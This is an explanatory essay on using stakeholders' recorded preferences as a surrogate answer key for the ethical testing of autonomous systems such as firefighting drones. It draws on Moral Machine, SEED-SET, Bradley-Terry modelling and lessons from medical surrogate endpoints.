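# Stakeholder preferences as the standard for ethical evaluation when there is no ground truth

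## Evaluating an autonomous system when nobody holds the right answers

Ethical evaluation of an autonomous system tests whether the system behaves rightly or acceptably, as distinct from whether it works. Engineers have begun to run such tests on drones, driverless vehicles and software that allocates electricity. They rarely have correct answers to test against, so many use the recorded choices of people with a stake in the system instead.

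*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for the ethical testing of autonomous systems, describes a simulated firefighting drone that circles a semi-urban area of houses, trees, food courts and sometimes a petrol station. For each building, the drone either sprays a chemical retardant or, if its detection is uncertain, holds off and keeps observing. The retardant is toxic, especially at higher strength, but holding off leaves a fire burning, and fire spreads more easily where buildings are close together. The simulator totals the chemical damage and the fire damage separately and also calculates the risk of spread.

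Real drones of this kind are close to service, though they have less discretion. KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026) describes a fleet that the fire department in Aspen, Colorado, could launch as early as 2027. AI-supported sensors work out the distance and wind speed, and the drone releases water or retardant at an angle and velocity to match. For now, the drones are not allowed to fly over populated areas, and a person must keep them in sight.

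Much of what an autonomous system does can be measured. *Towards Quadruped-Provided Localization and Active Tracking for Micro-UAVs* reports a 2026 experiment in which a small drone steered by motion-capture cameras strayed from its commanded path by a median of about 5.5 centimetres. San Bernardino County in California has ordered five firefighting drones, and its fire chief wants to stop 90% of fires before they exceed ten square feet. The department has released no results yet, according to AVweb's *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones*, but the share of fires stopped below that size would show whether the target had been met.

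An engineer choosing between spraying and waiting can measure the chemical in the soil and the area burnt, but still not know how much of the chemical is worth accepting to keep more land from burning.

### How an ordinary test works

In an ordinary test, an engineer collects cases, attaches a correct answer to each, runs the system on them and counts how often its output matches. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, describe a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric. The dataset contains the cases and their correct answers, and the metric scores how well the system's output matches those answers.

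An "answer key" can mean either the ground truth or the reference standard. Ground truth is the set of correct answers against which an engineer would check the system if anyone could observe them directly. The reference standard is the set of answers the engineer actually uses, correct or not. The two differ even for photographs. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a finding that widely used datasets, including the image collection ImageNet, contain labelling errors at an average rate of 3.3%, and some at up to 10%.

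Errors in an answer key make a score uncertain. Suppose a test has 100 cases with two possible answers each, the key is wrong in three of them, and a system matches the key in 90. The system is then right in at least 87 cases (if it matches the key in all three bad ones) and at most 93 (if it matches in none of them). If nobody knows how many entries in the key are wrong, a system that scores 90 could be right in any number of cases from 0 to 100. Researchers could estimate the number of errors in the image datasets because a second look at a photograph usually settles what is in it. An engineer cannot check a key for the drone's choices that way.

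The target of an evaluation is what the evaluator wants to find out, in this case whether the system's behaviour is ethically right or acceptable. A surrogate is a measure that stands in for a target that nobody can measure or that costs too much to measure. A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by the system, is responsible for it, or is consulted by its developers. For the drone, stakeholders include a householder under the flight path, the fire chief and perhaps a toxicologist. Preference data are recorded choices, rankings or ratings of options, most often judgements of which of two outcomes is better.

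The practice at issue is to use stakeholders' preference data as a surrogate for ethical rightness and build the reference standard from it. Language models are often tested in a similar way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations of these models' moral competence look mainly at whether a model can match human judgements. A moral judgement is a person's view of what ought to be done, which is not quite the same as a preference, but in both cases the answer key consists of people's responses.

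### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Researchers usually defend using stakeholder preferences as the standard by pointing out that ethical questions have no ground truth. They may mean that a correct answer exists but nobody can observe it, that no correct answer exists, or that people disagree too much to produce agreed labels. Stakeholder preferences serve a different purpose as a surrogate in each case.

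Medicine offers the clearest case of a right answer that exists but is hidden. A patient either has a disease or does not, but the test that would settle it may be too invasive to perform, or may not exist. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews how researchers evaluate a new test under these conditions. If they know how often the existing reference test errs, they can correct the new test's results algebraically. If they do not, they can ask a panel of experts to decide each case, or apply several imperfect tests and fit a statistical model that treats the patient's true state as an unobserved variable. The surrogate here is an estimate of the right answer, and it is better the closer it comes. The statistical models still depend on assumptions. The review mentions studies in which models with different assumptions about how the tests'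 errors were correlated all fitted the data well but gave different figures for the tests' accuracy.

Where no correct answer exists, an evaluation has nothing to estimate. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that moral dilemmas have no right answer "by design", because philosophers use them to bring out conflicts between theories. In one well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one person or, in the other version, pushes one person off a footbridge into its path. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would act in both cases, while a follower of Kant would at least refuse to push. But the conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a case built to bring out such a conflict may still have a right answer, and a convinced utilitarian thinks that these cases do. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, their rivals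 disagree, and an engineer cannot assume that either side is right.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contested example, a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules fix some of its behaviour. Within those rules it can collect finer data, but this disturbs wildlife more and intrudes more on people nearby. Autili and colleagues hold that several ways of balancing these effects may be ethically defensible, but somebody still has to pick one. The surrogate's job is then to help settle on an option. Since there is no single right answer to compare that option with, a critic would ask whether the procedure was fair and whether the people affected can live with the outcome.

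Whether votes are meant to estimate a right answer or settle a disagreement affects how they should be counted. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe both views. In the first, some candidates really are better than others, votes are noisy estimates of that quality, and the purpose of the count is to infer it. In the second, preferences are idiosyncratic and the purpose is to find a compromise that serves the voters' combined welfare. They prove that some familiar voting rules do not fit the first view. One is the Bucklin rule, which counts first choices, then adds second choices, and so on until some candidate has a majority. If voters err independently and in the same way, no pattern of error would make the Bucklin winner always the most likely correct answer. An evaluator therefore cannot choose a counting rule without first deciding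 what the votes are for.

Experts can disagree even when a right answer exists. Radiologists looking at the same scan may draw the edge of an organ in different places, although the organ does have an edge. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announces a US military research programme on decisions such as battlefield triage, describes how medical imaging specialists handle this. They compare the software's outlines with the distribution of outlines that experts drew, and call the software comparable to a human if its outlines fall within that distribution over many trials. The surrogate for the right answer must therefore represent the spread of expert views faithfully. Matt Turek, the programme's manager, treated disagreement and the lack of a right answer as one thing when he listed the marks of a difficult decision: "trusted decision-makers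 disagree, no right answer exists". A survey can show that decision-makers disagree, but not that there is no right answer.

These purposes are easy to confuse because the same data can serve all of them. Suppose ten experienced firefighters look at one simulated fire, and six would spray while four would wait. Spraying is about 69% likely to be right if a right answer exists, each firefighter independently finds it six times in ten, and nothing else favours either option. If there is no right answer, that percentage is meaningless, and the six votes matter only as a way for the ten to agree on a common rule. An evaluator who wants a faithful picture of expert opinion has no reason to choose between the options, since a drone that waits is doing what four in ten experts would do.

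It is not obvious whether the ethical evaluation of the firefighting drone has a hidden right answer or none at all. Parashar and colleagues write that subjective ethical evaluation lacks ground-truth values because nobody has direct access to the score a stakeholder would attach to an outcome. That score is in a sense a hidden answer, but it is a fact about how highly a person rates the outcome. Comparison questions are a reasonable way to uncover it. Whether the person rates outcomes rightly is a separate question, and Parashar and colleagues expressly decline to comment on the correctness of any ethical criterion.

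### From "agreed upon by society" to "practical surrogate"

The idea of falling back on what people think has a traceable history in computer science, and it changed on the way. An early statement comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who studied how to stop lenders, advertisers and universities from discriminating when they sort people by computer. Their principle was to treat similar individuals similarly. To make it exact they assumed a metric, a function *d* that gives the distance between any two people *x* and *y* for the task at hand, and required that

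D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) stands for the probabilities of the various outcomes for person *x*, and D for the distance between two such sets of probabilities. On the simplest choice of D, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points.

The evaluation then depends on where the metric *d* comes from. Dwork and colleagues wrote that the metric expresses ground truth, and that when ground truth is unavailable it may reflect the best available approximation "as agreed upon by society". This approximation concerned which people count as alike for a given purpose, and it was to be public and open to continual refinement. They expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they did not suggest using a poll.

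Six years later, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) applied the phrase, originally about measuring similarity between people, to ethics as a whole. In their paraphrase, Dwork and colleagues concede that we must use such an approximation when "ground-truth ethical principles" are not available. Noothigattu and colleagues asked how society could agree even on an approximation when ethicists cannot, and proposed aggregating people's opinions instead of waiting for agreement. They used some 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asked people to choose between the possible outcomes of unavoidable accidents with a driverless car. Aggregation differs greatly from agreement, because a vote yields a result even if a large minority rejects it.

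Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to automate only the decisions that technical solutions and legal constraints leave unsettled. The visitors' answers used for this can also serve as a test. LaCroix and Luccioni describe such a test, in which the answers are the dataset and the metric is how closely a system's decisions match them. They object that it measures agreement with the average opinion of a particular group of people, which is a sociological fact and at best a proxy for whether a decision is ethical.

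By 2026, engineers saw little need to defend the idea. Parashar and colleagues remark that "when no ground truth exists, preference data is a practical surrogate". This version no longer refers to society or agreement, only to the preferences of whichever stakeholder the evaluator has in mind. Their fire experiment didn't involve a stakeholder either. A large language model compared the scenarios using a written criterion, which favoured high chemical damage and a high risk of spread because the purpose was to find demanding test cases. Their argument for preference data is mainly practical. They add in the same sentence that the proposed method needs few comparisons and would take far fewer resources than training a language model on preferences from scratch.

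A surrogate's low cost is a reason to use it only if the evaluator can learn something about the target from it. Two questions therefore remain open: what justifies using people's preferences in place of the right answers, and what a score against those preferences shows. For example, if the drone's choices match those of its stakeholders nine times in ten, it is unclear what the fire department has learned about whether the drone chooses well.

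## How stakeholders' choices become a reference standard

To check the drone's choices against those of its stakeholders, an engineer needs an answer for every situation in the test, including ones no stakeholder has considered. So the engineer usually describes each outcome by a list of features, asks people which of two outcomes is better, fits a formula that predicts their answers, and scores the system with that formula.

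### From choices to a latent utility

Suppose the engineer describes the outcome of a fire by two features, chemical damage and fire damage. Stakeholders compare pairs of outcomes and pick the better one in each. The formula then gives every outcome an unobserved number, called its latent utility. The difference between two outcomes' latent utilities predicts which one people pick. In the simplest version, the latent utility is a weighted sum of the features. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) infers the weights from people's choices instead of asking for them directly, because people often struggle to put their preferences into words.

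The best-known formula for getting from latent utilities to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo described it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. If outcomes *a* and *b* have latent utilities s(a) and s(b), the probability that a person picks *a* is

P(a over b) = exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

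The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in utility. The main alternative is Thurstone's model, also known as the probit model. Here a person's impression of each outcome varies around an average μ, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the person picks whichever outcome seems better at that moment. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), which deals with judgements of qualities such as loudness, gives the resulting probability as

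P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In an invented example, the weights are −0.6 per unit of chemical damage and −0.4 per unit of fire damage. Spraying causes 3 units of chemical damage and 1 of fire damage, so its latent utility is −2.2. Waiting causes 8 units of fire damage and no chemical damage, so its latent utility is −3.2. The difference is 1, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a stakeholder will pick spraying with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The probit model, with a variance of ½ for each outcome, gives Φ(1), or about 84%.

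The 73% and 84% differ mostly because the two models measure utility in different units. In practice, the engineer starts from the recorded answers and finds the weights that make them most probable. If 73% of people had picked spraying, the probit model would fit that share with a smaller difference in utility, about 0.62. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the estimates from the two models as nearly identical.

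Only differences between latent utilities affect the predictions, so adding ten to every utility would change nothing, and there is no zero below which an outcome becomes unacceptable. If spraying and waiting are both terrible, the model still ranks one above the other. The size of a difference is easy to misread. Noothigattu and colleagues make this criticism of a system that ranked kidney patients using weights fitted to people's choices. If people prefer a young patient to an otherwise identical old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

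The engineer also has to assume something about what people are responding to when they choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied this for choices between short clips of behaviour, which engineers use to train systems. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most earlier work assumed that people add up the good and bad events within each clip, which favours the first car because nothing bad has happened to it yet. Knox and colleagues assumed instead that people judge how far each car's behaviour falls short of the best available, which favours the second. Their assumption predicted people's choices better and changed the values learned from those choices. An engineer who makes the wrong assumption can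 therefore misread sincere answers.

Gros and colleagues fitted a standard to people's choices about how an automated vehicle should act. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and removed two after attention checks. In each of 24 situations, participants chose one of two actions for the vehicle, or neither. Six attributes described the actions: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had lived, whether the vehicle broke the law, and environmental harm. A logistic model fitted to the answers predicted choices with an average accuracy of 63.8%.

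In situations involving serious harm, a severe injury has a weight of +0.455, a death −0.697, and a severe breach of the law by the vehicle −1.87. An unlawful manoeuvre that severely injures someone therefore scores about −1.42, and a lawful one that kills someone scores about −0.70. If the two are otherwise alike, an evaluator using these weights would mark the lawful, fatal manoeuvre as the right answer.

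Gros and colleagues also added a rule that applies before any weighing. If one action causes serious physical harm and the other at most a minor injury, the vehicle takes the less harmful one. They based this rule on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices. The main survey could not test the rule, the most important in the standard, because it never paired a serious harm with a minor one. The researchers left out such pairs because they expected people to ignore everything else in them.

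### The design of the Moral Machine

Most work of this kind uses far more answers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected through the Moral Machine website, which went online in June 2016. Each visitor saw a driverless car with failed brakes that would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and the other if it swerved. The visitor answered "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

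Each group had one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby in a pushchair, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Visitors answered in sessions of 13 dilemmas. Twelve of these tested the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each factor. The thirteenth was entirely random. In every dilemma, the website also varied whether the car would have to swerve to spare a group, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues calculate that this scheme allows about 26 million different dilemmas, not counting the entirely random ones.

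Because the website varied the factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each by averaging over the others, without fitting a latent utility. Each estimate is an average marginal component effect, the difference that the factor makes to a group's chance of survival. For age it was 0.49, meaning that visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Since one group always survives, this is roughly 75% against 25%.

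It is less clear what the clicks record. The question on the screen contains the word "should", so it calls for a moral judgement. But Awad and colleagues write in one place that visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable, and in another that they chose the most acceptable one. A visitor's preference and moral judgement could differ, since someone might prefer that the car spare a child but think it ought to ignore age.

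The dilemmas were also simpler than real accidents because the car could identify everyone and predict who would die with certainty. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. They warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer, partly because visitors chose whether to take part.

Other researchers have turned the results into a scoring system. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which language models answered 10,000 dilemmas of the same type. The researchers calculated each model's effects for the nine factors and measured the straight-line distance between these nine numbers and the human averages. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on one factor and 0.4 on another, and matched them on the rest, would be at a distance of 0.5. This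 measure weights all nine factors equally, so a model whose preference for saving humans over pets is too weak gets the same penalty as one that departs equally far from people's preference for the physically fit.

A system can also lose marks for following official guidance. Awad and colleagues note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. A system that obeyed this rule would have an age effect of zero and would lose marks for being 0.49 away from the human average.

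*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses the data, treating each of 137 countries as a single voter. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each country's answers to obtain 24 weights for that country. They left out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those where the fitted model predicted fewer than half of the answers it had been fitted to.

### A voting system built on the answers

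Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a formula for each visitor. They used an earlier portion of the data, with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They proposed collecting comparisons, learning a model of each voter's preferences, and combining these models into one summary model, which would pick the winning option when a vehicle meets a real dilemma.

Their utility model is a linear probit. They describe an outcome *x* by 23 numbers: two for whether the characters are passengers and whether they are crossing legally, 20 for how many there are of each type, and one for the total number of characters. Each voter has a list of 23 weights, β, and the voter's average utility for *x* is the weighted sum β·x. With a variance of ½ for each outcome, the probability that the voter picks *x* over *z* is

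P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z)).

The summary model is the average of the 1.3 million lists of weights. The vehicle calculates one weighted sum for each option and picks the option with the highest sum, which is fast enough for an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most common voting rules, applied to the summary model, would also make that option a winner.

To find out how much the averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's winner with the winner of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two options and in 95.1% of cases with ten. Both winners come from the fitted models, so these figures don't measure whether the system chooses as the voters would. The researchers point out that they could not check the learning step this way on the real data, because nobody knows which option the 1.3 million people would have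 chosen together.

Noothigattu and colleagues could check their method on simulated voters whose weights they had set themselves. With ten features, the learned models picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, accuracy fell to 74.6%. Real visitors to the website made only about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the 23 weights the researchers wanted to learn for each person, so very different sets of weights can fit a visitor's answers equally well. The researchers acknowledge the shortage and point to later work that predicted individual answers better by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution.

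A smaller group can give more answers per person. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that passes on donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who had a much greater stake in the decisions than visitors to a website about hypothetical car crashes. Many of them answered up to 100 questions about who should receive a donation. Noothigattu and colleagues report that models built from these answers predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

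### SEED-SET, a method for expensive tests

A website can show a dilemma to millions of people at almost no cost, but simulating a power grid or a drone flight takes time, and experts can answer only a limited number of questions. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Parashar and colleagues presented SEED-SET, which they designed to learn a stakeholder's preferences from few simulations and comparisons.

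The method separates what a simulator can measure from how a stakeholder judges it. A scenario *x*, such as the layout of buildings around the drone, leads to a set of objective metrics *y*, such as chemical damage and fire damage. The stakeholder sees only the metrics, and the method assigns each set of metrics a latent utility *z*. One Gaussian process predicts the metrics from the scenario, and a second predicts the latent utility from the metrics, using the probit formula and the stakeholder's comparisons. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value for any input, along with the uncertainty of the prediction, on the assumption that similar inputs give similar values.

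After each comparison, the method updates both models and looks for the next pair of scenarios to try. Its rule for picking them adds up three terms:

- how much the simulation is likely to reveal about the link between scenarios and metrics;
- how much the comparison is likely to reveal about the link between metrics and utility;
- how high the predicted utility of the outcome is.

The first two terms direct the search to places where the models are uncertain, and the third directs it towards outcomes that the stakeholder would rate highly.

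Parashar and colleagues state three assumptions. A1 is that the system under test does not change during testing and that the engineer knows the range of possible scenarios in advance. A2 is that users report their true ethical preferences and judge by the same criterion throughout, although individual answers may be noisy. How far real people meet this condition is an empirical question. A3 is that the engineer has a complete list of the relevant metrics from the start, which is demanding. In the drone example, the simulator adds up chemical damage over all the buildings, so a stakeholder who cares whether the damage falls on one household or is spread over twenty could not express that preference.

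The first case concerns where to install small local energy sources in a power grid. It uses two standard test networks, one with 5 connection points and one with 30. A scenario in the larger network consists of 40 numbers. The four metrics are how even the voltage is (called "fairness"), total cost, how well the plan serves rural or underserved areas (which Parashar and colleagues call "priority"), and resilience. Under the written criterion, priority came first and cost second, while fairness and resilience did not count. SEED-SET found better-scoring plans than the alternatives in both networks. A single Gaussian process that mapped scenarios directly to preferences beat random search in the small network but failed in the large one.

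In the second case, the fire, a scenario has 30 dimensions, of which only nine matter. SEED-SET again beat the alternatives, as well as versions of itself that lacked some of the three terms. Among those versions, searching only for high utility worked better than searching only for information. Across their experiments, Parashar and colleagues report that SEED-SET found up to twice as many optimal test cases as the alternatives and had 1.25 times better coverage of the possible scenarios.

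A high score for the grid means that the search found a plan the criterion favours. In the fire case, the criterion favoured toxic damage and a high risk of spread, so a high score means that the search found a difficult situation. Neither score measures how ethically the system behaved, and an engineer would still have to judge what the drone did in the difficult fires.

### Who answered, and what counted as success

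OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, stood in for stakeholders in all these experiments and followed a criterion in its instructions. Parashar told MIT News in *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* that people tire and become inconsistent after seeing hundreds or thousands of scenarios.

The researchers then needed to tell whether the search had found outcomes that GPT-4o preferred. They had no direct access to its preferences, so they wrote formulas by hand to stand in for them. The grid formula was priority minus half of cost, and the fire formula was chemical damage plus risk of spread. To check the grid formula, they had GPT-4o compare many of the grid plans in pairs and calculated a skill rating for each plan, as if the plans were players in a tournament. The ratings roughly followed the same trends as the formula.

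The experiments show that the method can recover a given criterion. The researchers wrote a rule, GPT-4o applied it, the statistical models learned from its answers, and a formula based on the same rule measured the result. Doing this efficiently with 40 variables is an achievement, and it could be useful to an engineer whose stakeholders had already agreed on a criterion. But the method would work just as well with a bad criterion. In one experiment, Parashar and colleagues tried two imaginary stakeholders, one who cared mainly about priority and one who cared mainly about low cost. For the second, the search settled on a cheap plan that did little for underserved areas.

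The experiments also don't show that any real stakeholder holds the criterion. In another test, GPT-4o had to find a fair compromise between a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator, each represented by a line in the instructions listing the metrics that person supposedly cared about. When the researchers deleted cost from the utility operator's line, the search moved to plans with higher priority and higher cost, which a real utility operator might have objected to.

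Parashar and colleagues also varied the language model, its randomness setting and the wording of the instructions in the fire case. The average score stayed between 5.2 and 5.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. This is good evidence of reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. It isn't evidence about whether the criterion is right, because the task was much the same in every version.

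The researchers acknowledge most of this. They decline to comment on whether any criterion is correct, and they state that their work assumes someone has supplied one and that it involved no human subjects research. They warn that language models may be sensitive to wording and context and need regular checks against human values, and that an incomplete list of metrics can make the tests inaccurate. According to MIT News, they still need a user study to learn whether the scenarios help people make real decisions.

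Parashar and colleagues ran one test with data from real people, a record of how travellers chose to get between Sydney and Melbourne. GPT-4o saw the details of 12 travellers and then judged which of two simulated travellers was more likely to prefer flying. The researchers compared the simulated travellers it picked with the real people who flew. Average travel time (115 against 125) and party size were close, but the average waiting time was 87% higher than in the real data and the average income 52% higher, which the researchers attributed to their simulator. Even a perfect match would have shown little about ethics, because the travellers chose what suited them and nobody asked them what anyone ought to do.

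### A criterion that no latent utility can represent

The full criterion for the power grid raises a further problem. GPT-4o had to compare two plans on priority first. If their priorities differed by no more than 0.5, it had to pick the cheaper plan, even if its priority was slightly lower. This sounds sensible, since it saves money wherever the loss to underserved areas is small. Consider three plans, with fictitious numbers for illustration:

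| Plan | Priority | Cost | Priority minus half of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

A and B differ by 0.4 in priority, which is within the threshold, so the criterion ranks B above A on cost. B and C also differ by 0.4, so it ranks C above B on cost. But A and C differ by 0.8, which is more than the threshold, so it ranks A above C on priority, and the three rankings form a cycle.

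No latent utility can reproduce these answers. B's utility would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's, which would make A's utility higher than itself. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists negative transitivity as a property that any preference based on a single utility must have. If someone prefers *x* to *y*, then any third option must be worse than *x* or better than *y*. By the criterion here, B is better than A, but C is neither worse than B nor better than A.

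The handcrafted score ranks the plans A, B, C. It agrees with the criterion on A versus C but reverses the other two comparisons. A model fitted to the comparisons would do no better. If GPT-4o followed the criterion perfectly and compared each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model would give all three plans the same utility and predict a 50% chance for every choice. An engineer would probably conclude from this that GPT-4o had answered at random, even though it had followed a fixed rule every time.

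This conflicts with assumption A2, that the answers come from a fixed latent utility plus noise. How much the conflict matters depends on how often the simulated plans form such cycles. The skill ratings could not show how often this happens, because they also give each plan a single number. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2020) presents a model that can represent cycles by using different utility functions for different pairs, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports dropping the single ranking for language models in particular. But an engineer who adopts such a model no longer has a single scale for scoring a system.

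The fault could instead lie with the criterion. Someone who moves from A to B and then from B to C accepts two losses that each seem too small to matter, but ends up with a plan that the criterion ranks below A. A stakeholder who saw this might want to change the criterion. Gros and colleagues' harm-first rule avoids cycles because it sorts outcomes into two fixed groups, regardless of how far apart they are. If the grid criterion did the same, with a boundary at a priority of 0.5, A and B would fall into the upper group and C into the lower one, and the ranking would be B, A, C. But a plan with a priority of 0.51 would then rank above one with 0.49, however much more it cost.

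## What a measure needs in order to stand in for another

Medical researchers have the most developed theory of when one measure can stand in for another. Ideally, a drug trial would show whether patients live longer or feel better, but that can take years and thousands of participants, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this the surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint. An engineer who scores a drone with a formula fitted to stakeholders' choices makes the same kind of substitution, with ethical rightness as the true endpoint.

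### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets (1996) report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that these ventricular arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the arrhythmias effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although no trial had shown that they prevented deaths. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States.

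The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial finally tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack also prevent deaths. Researchers first confirmed that the drugs worked on each patient's extra beats, then gave some patients a drug and others a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as Journal Watch (1991) reported. The researchers stopped both drugs early, and later results showed that a third drug in the trial, moricizine, also raised the risk of death. A doctor who looked only at heartbeats would have called the treatment a success, because it had suppressed the extra beats in every patient.

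The number of extra beats did predict death, but Fleming and DeMets stress that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Extra beats might be a sign of a damaged heart, and a drug could remove the sign without repairing the damage. A drug can also do harm unrelated to the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 randomised trials of treatments that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Cholesterol was therefore a good guide to the benefit of simvastatin but not to that of the earlier treatments as a group.

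A stronger correlation would not solve the problem. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows this with two straight lines, one for each treatment group. To use invented numbers, suppose that lower is better on both measures, and that each patient's true endpoint equals the surrogate in the control group but is one and a half times the surrogate in the treated group. If treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8, the average true endpoint rises from 10 to 12. The surrogate predicts every patient's outcome perfectly within each group, yet treatment improves the surrogate while making the true endpoint worse.

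### The Prentice criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate needs beyond correlation. He started from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the treatments under comparison make no difference. On his definition, a measure is a surrogate if a test of the null hypothesis for that measure is also a valid test of it for the true endpoint. Where the true endpoint is death, his main condition is

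λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)).

Here λ is the death rate at time *t*, *x* is the treatment, and S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate history, learning which treatment the patient received must tell them nothing more about the risk of death. Prentice also required that the surrogate carry some information about that risk:

λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t).

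For a true endpoint T that researchers measure only once, the main condition becomes P(T | S, x) = P(T | S). This condition must have failed for the arrhythmia drugs, because the patients who took them died more often than expected from their heartbeats.

The condition is hard to meet. Prentice discusses trials of breast cancer screening in which researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" has to be wide enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women within it face the same risk. Widening the definition to achieve the first makes the second harder. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

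A surrogate also works only for particular comparisons. Prentice expected that blood pressure might work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Evidence against a surrogate can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended the arrhythmia trial's result from heart attack patients to people with other heart conditions.

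For the firefighting drone, let T be whether the drone behaves rightly in a fire, S its score on the stakeholders' formula, and *x* the software that controls it. The criterion then requires programs with the same score to behave rightly equally often. Because the SEED-SET simulator records only the total chemical damage, a program that spreads the damage over twenty households could score the same as one that inflicts it all on a single household. If it matters ethically who bears the damage, the criterion fails, however accurately the formula predicts what stakeholders choose.

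### Validation needs cases where someone measured the target

Researchers can check a surrogate only on data that also include the true endpoint. Prentice recommended testing his conditions on such data, and said researchers would usually need a biological argument too. Later statisticians relaxed his criterion. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe methods that pool many trials to estimate how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. An imperfect surrogate can then be useful, because researchers know roughly how far to trust it. But these methods need many trials that measured both. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service, requires anyone who relies on a surrogate to provide evidence of the link. Even in medicine such evidence is scarce, and *Heterogeneity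 of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* (2023) notes that few data sets contain both measures.

There is no data set of direct measurements of ethical rightness. The nearest substitute is a set of cases on which almost everyone would agree, such as that the drone must not spray a toxic chemical over a crowded food court when nothing is burning. An engineer should check whether the stakeholders' formula gets such cases right, because a formula that gets them wrong is unfit to serve as a standard.

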